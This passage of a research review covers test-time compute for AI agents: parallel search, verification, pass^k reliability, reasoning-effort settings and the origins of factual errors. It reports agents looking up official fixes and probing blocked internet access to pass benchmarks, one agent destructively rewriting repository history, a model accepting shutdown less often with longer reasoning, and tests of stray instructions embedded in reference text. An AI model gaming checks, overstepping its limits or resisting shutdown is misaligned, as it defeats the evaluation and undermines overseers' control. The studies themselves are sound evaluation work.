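Lin, Liew and colleagues (2026), in *W&D*, varied both the number of turns and the number of tool calls in each turn. They ran GPT-5 at medium effort on 100 BrowseComp questions. Without tools, it answered eight correctly. With tools, the number of correct answers was:

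| Tool calls per turn | Limit of 10 turns | 25 turns | 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 55 | 66 |
| 3 | 48 | 68 | 68 |
| 5 | 53 | 65 | 60 |
| 8 | 56 | 67 | 63 |

With a limit of ten turns, each increase in calls per turn helped. With a limit of 100 turns, five or eight calls per turn did worse than three. The agent making eight calls per turn averaged about 15 turns and roughly 110 calls per question, while the agent making one call at a time made about 45 calls and scored slightly higher. One likely reason is that an agent has to choose all eight queries before it reads any of the results. In the opera house example, extra queries in the first turn could not have used Utzon's name. Differences of a few questions in 100 could also be due to chance.

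Moderate parallel searching saved money. At the 100-turn limit, making three calls per turn instead of one cut the cost of the whole set from $102.50 to $65.70, and the agent finished about 40 per cent sooner. Parallel calls also exposed some faulty results. In one case, a tool failed to load a document about university tuition fees and its summariser invented the contents. The agent that made one call accepted the invented contents, while the agent that made several searched again because it got conflicting answers.

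The benefit of extra turns also depends on the model. On *BrowseComp-V³* (2026), a benchmark that combines browsing with images, raising the turn limit helped a model with 235 billion parameters more than one with 8 billion.

Argus's accuracy on BrowseComp rose with more searching, from 55.0 per cent with 0.4 million Searcher tokens to 86.2 per cent with 25.6 million. That is about five points for each doubling of tokens, with no sign of levelling off. The model uses 3 billion parameters per token, so by the 2N rule the largest setting takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per question, about 2,200 times as much as a plain 500-token answer from a model with 70 billion parameters.

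Extra tokens helped much less when the Searchers worked independently. A majority vote among eight of them scored 56.2 per cent, and a model that combined their results scored 56.5. Argus scored 74.5 with eight initial Searchers, but it could send out more, so the computation was not equal. Argus still scored 69.3 when its Navigator received the same evidence as plain text instead of a graph. The graph's structure therefore accounts for less than half of Argus's lead, and the follow-up searches probably account for the rest.

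### Choosing among several searches

Voting works poorly here because the right answer may turn up in only one or two attempts. But checking a candidate is often much easier than finding it, since the agent can test a specific name against each clue in the question. *FINEVERIFY* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference. A model splits the question into separate requirements, about 13 for a typical question in BrowseComp-Plus, a version of the test with a fixed collection of documents. It then searches for evidence on each requirement and marks it as supported, not found or contradicted. A candidate's score is the share of requirements that are supported, so a wrong answer with support for 12 of 13 scores 0.92. The search stops early if a candidate scores 1.

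On 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 53.3 per cent with one attempt to 64.0 per cent with four attempts and this check. A majority vote among the four scored 56.0. Asking the model to verify each candidate and give it one overall score reached 63.3, so splitting the question gained only one more correct answer. The difference was larger with more attempts. On another 200 questions, FineVerify reached 70.0 per cent with 16 attempts, while voting barely improved. (The researchers had corrected ten errors in this second set that their own method helped to find, which makes the first set the cleaner test.)

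When at least one of four attempts on the second set was correct, FineVerify chose a correct one 99.2 per cent of the time. Its overall accuracy was 60.5 per cent, so in nearly all its failures, no attempt had found the answer. On one live-web benchmark, its selection accuracy fell to 89.0 per cent. Making four attempts and checking them raised the cost per BrowseComp-Plus question from 9 to 44 cents.

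A method that needs less compute uses the retrieved documents to weight the votes. *Beyond Confidence* (Kook, So and colleagues, 2026) first shows why a model's own confidence is a poor weight for search agents. A model gives high probability to words it copies from its context, even when the source page is irrelevant. In the paper's main test, the median attempt copied 93 per cent of its content words from retrieved documents, and confidence stayed high even on questions that every attempt got wrong.

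They instead weight each vote by word overlap:

weight = largest share of the answer's words found in any one retrieved document

If three attempts give one answer with weights of 0.3 each, and two give another with weights of 0.6 each, the second answer wins by 1.2 to 0.9. The calculation needs no extra model calls. Across four benchmarks and five models, overlap weighting scored at least as well as plain voting and confidence-weighted voting in all 20 combinations. In the best case, with eight attempts per question, plain voting scored 62.0 per cent, confidence weighting 65.7 and overlap weighting 71.1. Numbers and names provided most of the useful signal. High overlap shows that an answer resembles a retrieved page, but the page may be wrong.

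All of these benchmarks score only the final answer. Kook and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues gave their judge models the question, the reference answer and the agent's answer, and the judges did not check citations. An agent that gives the right answer gets full marks even if it links to an irrelevant page. Argus records a web address for every finding, but its score of 86.2 per cent does not measure whether those pages support its claims. An agent that searches more and answers better may not cite better.

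## Does more thinking make answers more reliable?

Higher effort usually raises a model's average score. But a higher average doesn't guarantee more consistent answers, because systems with the same average can differ in reliability.

### Three ways to count successes

Researchers who run an agent k times on each task can report three numbers:

- average success, or pass@1: the share of all attempts that succeed
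- coverage, or pass@k: the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds
- all-k success, or pass^k: the chance that all k attempts succeed

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) shows that if attempts at a task are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all-k success, the chance that all k attempts succeed, is pᵏ. An agent that solves a task 90 per cent of the time would therefore solve it ten times in a row only about 35 per cent of the time. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) treats coverage, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, as an optimistic bound on ability and all-k success as a pessimistic one. It criticises the common practice of reporting only average success, often from a single run.

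The formula holds for one task and gives misleading results for a whole benchmark. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) ran current models eight times on a set of auditing tasks, with these results in per cent:

| Model | Average | Both of 2 runs | All 8 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69 | 60 | 44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44 | 33 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44 | 29 | 13 |
| Kimi K3 | 29 | 17 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28 | 22 | 18 |

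Opus 5.5 passed 44 per cent of the tasks in all eight runs. If it had a 69 per cent chance of passing every task, that figure would be only 5 per cent. The actual figure is higher because Opus 5.5 passes some tasks almost always and others rarely. Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have nearly the same average, but Gemini passed 18 per cent of the tasks in all eight runs, while Kimi passed no task in all eight.

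When a task has been attempted more than k times, researchers estimate all-k success as the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes. With six successes in eight attempts, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate for two attempts is 54 per cent. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, uses this method and notes that the estimate predicts fresh attempts only if they are independent and the model and its software stay the same.

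The gap between coverage and all-k success can be wide. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.7 per cent of attempts. It solved 89.4 per cent of the tasks at least once (coverage) and 10.9 per cent every time (all-k success). Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5 per cent of attempts and solved 47.5 per cent of the tasks every time.

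*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores consistency separately from accuracy. For a task with success rate p, the score is (2p − 1)². It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent's score therefore drops from 1 to 0 when it goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time, even though it has become more useful. All-k success, the chance that all k attempts succeed, can't fall in that case, so it is a better guide for someone who wants correct answers.

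Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than those without reasoning, but their advantage was smaller in reliability than in accuracy. The overall reliability score also covers how well an agent handles rewording and faulty tools, and how well its confidence matches its results. Because the two groups of models also differ in training, comparing effort settings within a single model gives cleaner evidence about the effect of more thinking.

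### Eight models at different effort settings

In October 2026, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, compared eight models at three to five settings each. They used four benchmarks:

- AIME 2026: 30 mathematics problems, ten attempts each
- GPQA Diamond: 198 graduate-level science questions, four attempts each
- Terminal-Bench 2.1: 89 command-line tasks, one attempt each
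- SWE-Bench Pro: a sample of 44 software-engineering tasks, one attempt each

The software repositories in SWE-Bench Pro can include their own later history, and with it the official fix. The team therefore also ran a corrected version that had no history and very limited internet access. The table gives the percentage correct at each model's lowest and highest tested reasoning settings, leaving out runs with reasoning switched off:

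| Model | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Pro, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7 → 96.7 | 49.4 → 70.8 | 47.7 → 56.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.7 → 97.0 | 65.2 → 74.2 | 50.0 → 61.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.7 → 99.7 | 76.4 → 82.0 | 59.1 → 59.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.3 → 97.3 | 57.3 → 75.3 | 56.8 → 50.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 86.3 → 90.7 | 71.9 → 71.9 | 54.5 → 43.2 |
| Inkling | 77.7 → 94.3 | 31.5 → 37.1 | 25.0 → 54.5 |
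| Kimi K3 | 65.7 → 90.7 | 77.5 → 73.0 | 54.5 → 70.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96.3 → 95.3 | 56.2 → 69.7 | 54.5 → 72.7 |

On AIME, seven of the eight models improved, by 3 to 25 points. On GPQA Diamond, the three GPT-5.6 models gained 2 to 8 points. Most models also improved on the two agent benchmarks, but those results are much less certain. With 44 tasks, each task is worth 2.3 points, and the confidence intervals are nearly 30 points wide.

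For one model, the AIME scores are enough to show that all-k success rose too. Claude Sonnet 5 got 217 of its 300 attempts right at low effort, so it solved at most 21 of the 30 problems all ten times. At extra-high effort it made eight mistakes in 300 attempts, so it solved at least 22 problems all ten times. The true improvement is probably larger, since 21 is the highest possible count at low effort and 22 is the lowest possible at extra-high effort.

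#### Tasks solved at low effort and failed at high

A model can fail tasks at a higher effort setting that it solved at a lower one, and average scores don't show this. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of the 89 terminal tasks at high effort and 73 at extra-high, where it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved at high. Each of the eight models failed at least one terminal task at its highest setting that it had solved at its lowest. Inkling, an open-weight model from Thinking Machines Lab, solved 16 more GPQA Diamond questions overall at medium effort than at low, but failed all four attempts at five questions that it had solved at low effort.

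Some reversals are bound to happen by chance. If a model solves a task half the time at both effort settings, a single run at each will show a success at the lower setting and a failure at the higher one a quarter of the time. To measure this effect, Sun and colleagues analysed published results from DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks with four runs at each setting. They counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher setting failed. Every model still lost at least one task at each step up, but at rates "comparable to chance". Sun and colleagues therefore don't claim that higher effort made any particular task less likely to succeed.

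The fall from 76 to 73 in Sol's result is very weak evidence that extra-high effort is worse than high effort, which supports their caution. Thirteen tasks changed outcome between the two settings, eight for the worse and five for the better. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur 58 per cent of the time.

The reversals still matter to anyone who runs a task once. If extra-high effort solved those eight tasks almost every time, it would almost never have failed all of them in a single run. Much of the variation between runs remains at high effort, so solving a task at a lower setting doesn't guarantee solving it at a higher one. The caveat about chance doesn't apply to the two findings about costs and how agents work.

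#### The cost of extra effort on easy tasks

Sun and colleagues looked only at tasks that a model solved at every effort setting, to separate wasted effort from useful effort. On these tasks the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest, though most increases were smaller. GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost rose 2.5-fold on Terminal-Bench between low and extra-high effort, and from $0.27 to $1.24 per task on the original SWE-Bench Pro.

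Much of the increase on SWE-Bench Pro came from reprocessing the task's growing history with each model call. Sol made 28.4 calls per task at extra-high effort and 14.7 at low effort. Switching reasoning off didn't reliably save money. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna always solved, it made 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, and running it with reasoning off cost 4.6 times as much.

#### Looking up the fix

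Agents also tried to look up answers more often at higher effort. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol read the official fix in the repository's history on 7 of 44 tasks (15.9 per cent) at low effort and 33 (75.0 per cent) at extra-high. In the corrected version, it still tried to find answers online on 9.1 per cent of tasks at low effort and 68.2 per cent at extra-high, but the restrictions blocked it.

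Sol's score on the original version rose from 61.4 per cent at low effort to 77.3 at extra-high, but on the corrected version it was 59.1 per cent at both settings. The sample is small, but the look-ups may account for Sol's entire gain on the original. They can't explain every model's improvement, since DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 18 points on the corrected version. At their highest settings, all eight models scored lower on the corrected version than on the original, by 11 to 30 points.

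Agents also checked their work more at higher effort, both on tasks they passed and on tasks they failed. More checking doesn't help if the agent checks for the wrong thing. On one terminal task, GLM-5.2 had to clean up a software repository. At maximum effort, it checked its work more than in its lower-effort run, but it also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a saved change it was supposed to keep. The lower-effort run passed.

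### Escalating after a failed check

Sun and colleagues propose starting each task at the lowest reasoning setting and retrying at the highest only if the first answer fails a check. They call this naïve laddering. In their recorded results, its success rate can't be lower than that of the highest setting alone, because it keeps every success from the first attempt and uses the highest setting's result for the other tasks.

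The saving depends on how often the cheap attempt works. Suppose low effort solves a share p of tasks and costs a fraction c of a high-effort run. The average cost, relative to always using high effort, is:

relative cost = c + (1 − p)

Laddering saves money when c is less than p. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol's low setting cost about 40 per cent as much as extra-high on the tasks it always solved, and it solved 76 per cent of all tasks. The formula predicts a saving of about 37 per cent, but the actual saving was 17.4 per cent, probably because tasks that fail the first time tend to be expensive. On a slightly smaller set of tasks, Sol's success rate rose from 83.0 to 88.6 per cent with laddering. All eight models solved more Terminal-Bench tasks with laddering, but four of them cost more, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose cost rose by 88 per cent. The median savings on the other benchmarks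 were 25.3 per cent for AIME, 41.5 per cent for GPQA Diamond and 15.5 per cent for the corrected SWE-Bench Pro.

Part of the gain in success comes simply from having a second attempt. The DeepSWE results allow a fairer comparison, in which every policy gets one retry after a failure. For GPT-5.6 Sol they were:

| First attempt, then retry | Success | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Low, then low | 59.6% | $1.69 |
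| Low, then extra-high | 76.8% | $3.80 |
| Extra-high, then extra-high | 79.9% | $6.04 |

Two attempts at extra-high effort solved the most tasks, but laddering came within about three percentage points of that for 63 per cent of the cost. The gap was wider for GPT-5.6 Luna, which solved 57.1 per cent with laddering and 70.6 per cent with two extra-high attempts.

All of these figures depend on being able to tell reliably whether the first answer was right. Sun and colleagues used the benchmarks' own graders, which ordinary users don't have. They also asked models to choose an effort level from the task description alone, but this was not consistently better than choosing at random.

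A faulty check can accept a wrong answer, so that laddering stops early and returns it, or reject a right one, so that the user pays for a second run and may get a worse answer. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, found 28 defects in the automatic graders they had built for 23 software tasks. Twenty-four rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work, and in all but one case the team had at first blamed the model. One grader gave full marks to a fluid-dynamics program that simulated nothing. The program used formulas from the task description and reported its own error as zero, and the grader relied on that figure without recalculating it.

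Some tasks can't be safely repeated. Li and colleagues reset their simulated business systems before each attempt, but a company can't do that after an agent refunds the wrong customer. Many failed runs in their study also ended normally after valid actions, so neither the agent's reply nor its record of tool calls reliably showed whether the task was complete.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

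Chance can't explain every case in which a model does worse with more reasoning. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. In a controlled set-up, they asked the model for more or less reasoning. In a natural set-up, they let it choose how long to reason, collected five answers to each question and compared those that used shorter reasoning with those that used longer reasoning.

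In the simplest task, the model must count the user's fruits, an apple and an orange, when the prompt also contains irrelevant probabilities or computer code. The answer is always two. With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right. When it reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell to 85 to 90 per cent with irrelevant mathematics and about 80 per cent with irrelevant code. In the natural set-up, when the question contained five distracting statements, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70 per cent on its shortest answers to 30 per cent on its longest.

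The models' written reasoning suggested several explanations. On the fruit question, models often considered the simple answer but then returned to the irrelevant details, apparently trying to use everything in the prompt. When a trivial question resembled a famous puzzle such as the birthday paradox, they tried to apply the puzzle's known solution. OpenAI's o3 did better on these questions when the researchers added more distractions, which made the puzzle harder to recognise.

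In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study predicted grades best by far, with a correlation of 0.73. With more reasoning, Opus 4 gave less weight to study and more to sleep and stress, which seem relevant but predict grades poorly. Adding a few students with known grades to the prompt largely fixed this. On logic puzzles in the natural set-up, models often tested every possibility and repeatedly doubted sound deductions in their longest answers. The token limit wasn't the obstacle, since a direct solution to the largest puzzle takes about 6,400 tokens and the models could use 16,000 for reasoning.

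The natural set-up provides weaker evidence that length causes mistakes. Confusion may make a model write more, so its longest answers would be worse even if length did no harm. The controlled set-up largely avoids this problem, and its results were more mixed. Opus 4 still got worse on the fruit questions, but R1 no longer declined steeply. On the logic puzzles, Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and then recovered. None of the models declined on standard arithmetic tests.

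Longer reasoning also changed some models' stated attitudes. When asked about being switched off, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted it less often as reasoning increased (47 per cent of answers, down from 60), while o3 accepted it slightly more often (76 per cent, up from 72).

#### Later tests

Later studies found declines mainly when the input contained distracting material. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) used the natural method on four benchmarks. Without distracting documents, longer answers were worse on two and better on the other two. With misleading documents chosen to look relevant, longer answers were worse for every model on every benchmark. This comparison has the same weakness as the original, which is that confused models may write more.

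*The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) avoids that problem by switching reasoning on and off. It placed stray instructions inside reference text and tested whether models ignored them. Reasoning made Qwen3 models worse at this up to about 32 billion parameters, but it helped larger mixture-of-experts models. The decline may therefore become less common as models improve, at least on this task.

Models can also abandon a correct answer within a single chain of thought, even when no one asks them to revise it. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models reached the right answer, then switched to an incorrect line of reasoning. Another study it cites found that models lengthened their reasoning mostly by revising what they had already written.

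### How the gains compare with the losses

Raising reasoning effort can help one model and hurt another on the same questions. In *CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a model sees seven images from inside a simulated physical apparatus and has to work out which outside controls changed at each of six steps. An answer counts as correct only if all six steps are right. On 200 questions, going from low to high effort raised GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy from 59.5 to 74.0 per cent and lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 15.5 to 8.0 per cent. If the two sets of Gemini answers were independent, chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in 50. Lin, Yang and colleagues suggest that a model may notice more details in the images at higher effort, misread them and build on the mistake. Sol also did worse at high effort on one apparatus, falling from seven correct answers to five, but that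 apparatus had only ten questions.

More thinking can also make an agent focus too narrowly. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) found that high effort raised the overall scores of five models by 2.7 to 5.7 points but lowered that of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 3.7. Some of its tests contain a problem that nobody has been asked to fix, which the agent can find only by looking around a shared workspace. On those tests where Kimi could solve the main task alone, its pass rate fell from 52 to 27 per cent at high effort. It wrote 26 per cent more but made 54 tool calls per run instead of 89, so it read less of the workspace.

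How often higher effort helps depends on the models and tasks tested. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which used models from 2025, found that higher effort brought no improvement in 21 of 36 comparisons. More recent agents have shown much larger gains. On *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents as colleagues in a simulated organisation, going from low to the highest effort raised the pass rate of Claude Opus 5.5 by 26.3 percentage points and that of GPT-6.2 Astra by 13.5. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro had to complete five tasks in a row, which is a demanding test of consistency because one failure spoils the run. Higher effort raised the share of complete runs from 55 to 100 per cent, and from 10 to 90 per cent in a harder version.

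Higher effort is a good choice for clearly stated math problems and many coding tasks. The average gains are large, and most of the clearest declines come from tasks that researchers designed to produce them. But some ordinary uses resemble those tasks. For example, a search agent fills its context with pages that are only partly relevant, and *Lost in the Noise* found that longer answers were consistently worse in that condition.

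Consistency improves less clearly when a question has no single right answer. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) repeated requests for recommendations and measured how much the lists overlapped, from 0 for no shared items to 1 for identical lists. Between low and high effort, the overlap rose from 0.50 to 0.54 for one model and fell from 0.61 to 0.59 for another. The paper attributes about 0.005 of the rise and 0.015 of the fall to effort, both smaller than the measurement uncertainty. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates errors that a model repeats from errors that vary between runs, and finds that the varying errors make up a larger share when models reason and act for longer. The total number of errors can still fall while the remaining ones become harder to predict.

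## Where do factual errors arise?

Suppose a model writes a report that gives the wrong founding year for a museum. The year may be missing from the model's weights, or the model may have failed to recall it in response to the question. Post-training may have taught the model to state guesses as facts. The model may have become more confident in a doubtful date while reasoning. It may have copied the year from a page that was wrong. Or one agent in the harness may have changed the year while summarising another agent's notes. These causes all produce the same mistake, but each needs a different remedy. The simplest experiments switch search off, which removes the last two causes.

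### What the weights contain

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to distinguish the facts a model lacks from those it has but cannot produce. They wrote ten questions about each fact and collected eight answers to each question.

Two of the ten questions test whether a fact is encoded. The model sees the opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before the answer. Without reasoning first, it must either complete the sentence or answer a question about it. The fact counts as encoded if the model answers either question correctly most of the time.

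Four other questions test whether the fact is known, and they come without the article. Two wordings ask for the fact in the order in which the article gives it, and two ask for it in reverse. For example, a direct question asks which bassist formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. The reverse question names the bassist, Bobby Paterson, and asks for the band. A fact counts as known only if most answers to all four questions are right. (The remaining four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.)

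Each fact then falls into one of five groups, which the team calls knowledge profiles. The table gives the percentage of facts in each group for four of the models:

| | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded, known without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 56.6 | 36.2 |
| Encoded, known only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 |
| Encoded, not known | 10.9 | 12.2 | 17.6 | 31.6 |
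| Not encoded, known with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Not encoded, not known | 1.6 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 23.1 |

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98 per cent of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95 per cent. Without thinking, both models failed to recall some facts they had encoded, amounting to 26 per cent of all the facts for Gemini and 34 per cent for GPT-5. With thinking, Gemini recalled 58 per cent of these missed facts and GPT-5 recalled 64 per cent. Across all the models trained to reason, the share was 40 to 65 per cent.

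Larger models mainly encoded more facts. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share of facts neither encoded nor known fell from 85 to 23 per cent, while the share encoded but not known rose from 13 to 32 per cent.

Gemini 3 Pro encoded most rare facts but often failed to recall them without thinking. It encoded 94.5 per cent of facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and 99.5 per cent from the most-visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3 per cent of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6 per cent of the popular ones. Thinking raised recall by 20 percentage points for the rare facts and 11 for the popular ones.

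### Does the test measure stored knowledge?

Calderon and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle for frontier models is now recall rather than storage. But part of the gap between the facts a model encodes and the facts it knows comes from how they score the tests. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tests, but counts as knowing it only if it passes all of the other four. Suppose a model passed each of the six tests on 90 per cent of facts, and the results were independent. It would count as encoding 99 per cent of the facts but knowing only 66 per cent, even though the tests were equally hard.

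Real results are not independent, so the number of questions counted explains less of the gap than this, but it does matter. GPT-5 recalled 83 per cent of its encoded facts when only the two direct questions counted, and 65 per cent when all four did. About half of its recall failures would therefore not affect a user who asked only direct questions.

The article's opening, about 100 words long, may also help the model infer an answer it has not stored, because it can narrow the possibilities considerably. The team chose facts that seemed hard to guess, and the smallest Gemma model encoded only 14 per cent of them when given the same passages, so the passages do not make the answers obvious. A larger model could still infer more from them. The share of encoded facts stayed high even when 99 per cent of answers had to be right. This rules out lucky guesses but not inference, since a model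 can infer an answer as consistently as it recalls one. A better test would use facts newer than the training data, which the model could only get right by inference.

The multiple-choice questions provide some independent support. Most models did no worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when they could choose from four options, but did worse when they had to produce the answer, so they had apparently learned the connection in both directions. Thinking also recovered fewer than 20 per cent of the facts that models had not encoded, as expected if it mostly helps recall. For Gemini 3 Pro, that group contained only about 40 facts.

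The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the team's. For nearly all of these facts, a frontier model can give the answer when given the surrounding passage, but it often fails when given only a question. Many wrong answers therefore do not come from a complete lack of information. This result does not establish that models store 95 per cent of facts in general, because Wikipedia covers relatively prominent subjects and developers probably favour it as training data.

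### Why models guess

A model that cannot recall a fact may generate a plausible falsehood, which researchers call a hallucination, instead of answering "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues trace them first to pretraining. Some facts follow no pattern: nothing about a person's name reveals a birthday, so a model can learn the date only from text that states it. The paper proves that producing true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones:

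error rate when generating ≳ 2 × error rate when classifying statements as valid or not

For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, a base model's error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Facts that appear once matter because their number can be used to estimate how many facts are missing from the data, a method that goes back to Alan Turing.

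The bound assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match how often its statements are true, which pretraining encourages. It does not make errors inevitable in a finished system, because a program could avoid them by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and replying "I don't know" to everything else. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a separate proof that every language model must hallucinate on at least one possible input. That proof counts any output that differs from the correct answer as a hallucination, which would normally include "I don't know".

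Post-training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages it. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The correctness rewards used to train R1-Zero and Search-R1 have the same form, so reinforcement learning can directly teach a model to guess.

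Human ratings may also contribute to factual errors. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers. A reward model trained on their choices can therefore score a plausible but false answer above an admission of uncertainty.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each test question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75 per cent, a wrong answer loses three points. (The paper gives the penalty as two, but its formula gives three.) If a model is 60 per cent confident, the expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should decline. At 80 per cent, the expected score is 0.2 points.

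This argument shows that the scoring rewards guessing, but not how much of the guessing in current models comes from it. Measuring that would require training the same base model under both kinds of scoring. The remedy also needs a model that can judge its own confidence. Base models often do this well on multiple-choice questions, but Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart in which GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy less closely after reinforcement learning.

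### How thinking helps and harms recall

Thinking can help a model even with a question that needs only one fact. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found two reasons, one of which is that extra computation provides part of the benefit, whatever the words mean. The team replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6 per cent without reasoning to 26.2 per cent with the filler on one set of questions, and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on another. On the first set, the benefit grew until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens, then shrank.

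The other reason is that related facts help the model recall the right one. Without reasoning, the model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and got the answer. It also answered correctly with reasoning off when the prompt included this list with the answer removed. When filler of the same length replaced the list, the model named the seventh king.

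The model generates these helpful facts itself, so they may be false. Gekhman and colleagues checked each one with a model that could search the web. On the first set of questions, 41.4 per cent of attempts with only true intermediate facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4 per cent of those with at least one false fact. On the second set, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 per cent.

Much of this difference may arise because hard questions produce both false facts and wrong answers. The researchers therefore compared attempts at the same question. They plotted the success rate of attempts with false facts against that of attempts without them, and found slopes of 0.84 and 0.86. If false facts made no difference, the expected slope would be 1. The effect is much smaller than the raw figures suggest, and some of it could come from random error in the success rates, which would also flatten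 the slope. Some of the groups compared had as few as ten attempts.

Choosing only attempts with true facts raised accuracy by about three percentage points on each set. But the checker needed web access to do this, and could have used it to look up the answer.

#### Longer thinking and confident errors

Both of these studies compared thinking with no thinking. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) examined longer thinking and found a different effect. Zhao, Hooi and Ng tested 14 models on three sets of factual questions without search, and told most of the models to answer only when sure. More reasoning rarely raised accuracy consistently, and it often increased the share of questions answered wrongly. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, that share rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for OpenAI's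 o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b.

The increase came mostly from a greater willingness to answer:

share of questions answered wrongly = share attempted × error rate among attempts

Suppose a model attempts 40 of 100 questions at low effort and gets 20 wrong. At high effort, it attempts 70 and gets 45 wrong. Its accuracy has risen from 20 to 25 per cent, but its wrong answers have more than doubled. For gpt-oss-20b, 95 per cent of the new errors on SimpleQA were on questions it had declined at lower effort. Grok-3 mini, by contrast, made fewer errors at higher effort, and in 93 per cent of the cases where an error disappeared, it had declined to answer rather than answered correctly.

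The reasoning of gpt-oss-20b suggests how a guess becomes a confident answer. In one example, the model first wrote that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details and ended up "fairly sure" of the same wrong year. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias. They also found that wrong answers first appeared 17 per cent of the way through the reasoning at high effort, compared with 46 per cent at low effort. Because the high-effort reasoning was more than eight times as long, the wrong answer probably still appeared later in absolute terms, but the model spent a larger share of its reasoning with that answer already in the context.

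Zhao and colleagues also prove that a model's reasoning cannot contain more information about the answer than the question and the weights do. Reasoning can still help when the model has the information but has difficulty accessing it, which fits the findings on recall.

More reasoning can reduce factual errors when the model can also search, because search brings in new information. On BrowseComp-Plus, more reasoning with search raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 41.2 to 53.0 per cent and cut its wrong answers from 16.6 to 8.0 per cent. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised wrong answers by over 10 percentage points.

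All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, and the newest in the Google and Technion study are GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. The rates may therefore be quite different for models from late 2026, although the limit on information also applies to them.

### When retrieval supplies the wrong material

Search cannot correct an error unless it finds the right document. In the FineVerify experiments, nearly all failures were on questions where no attempt had found the answer. When search fails, the model must either report that it found nothing or answer from its weights, with the same incentive to guess as before. Search can also return pages that look relevant but do not help, and *Lost in the Noise* found that longer reasoning made answers worse when such pages were present.

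Even a relevant page may conflict with what the model remembers. Neither source deserves trust in every case. If memory is right with probability m and the page with probability s, independently, then when they disagree and one of them is right:

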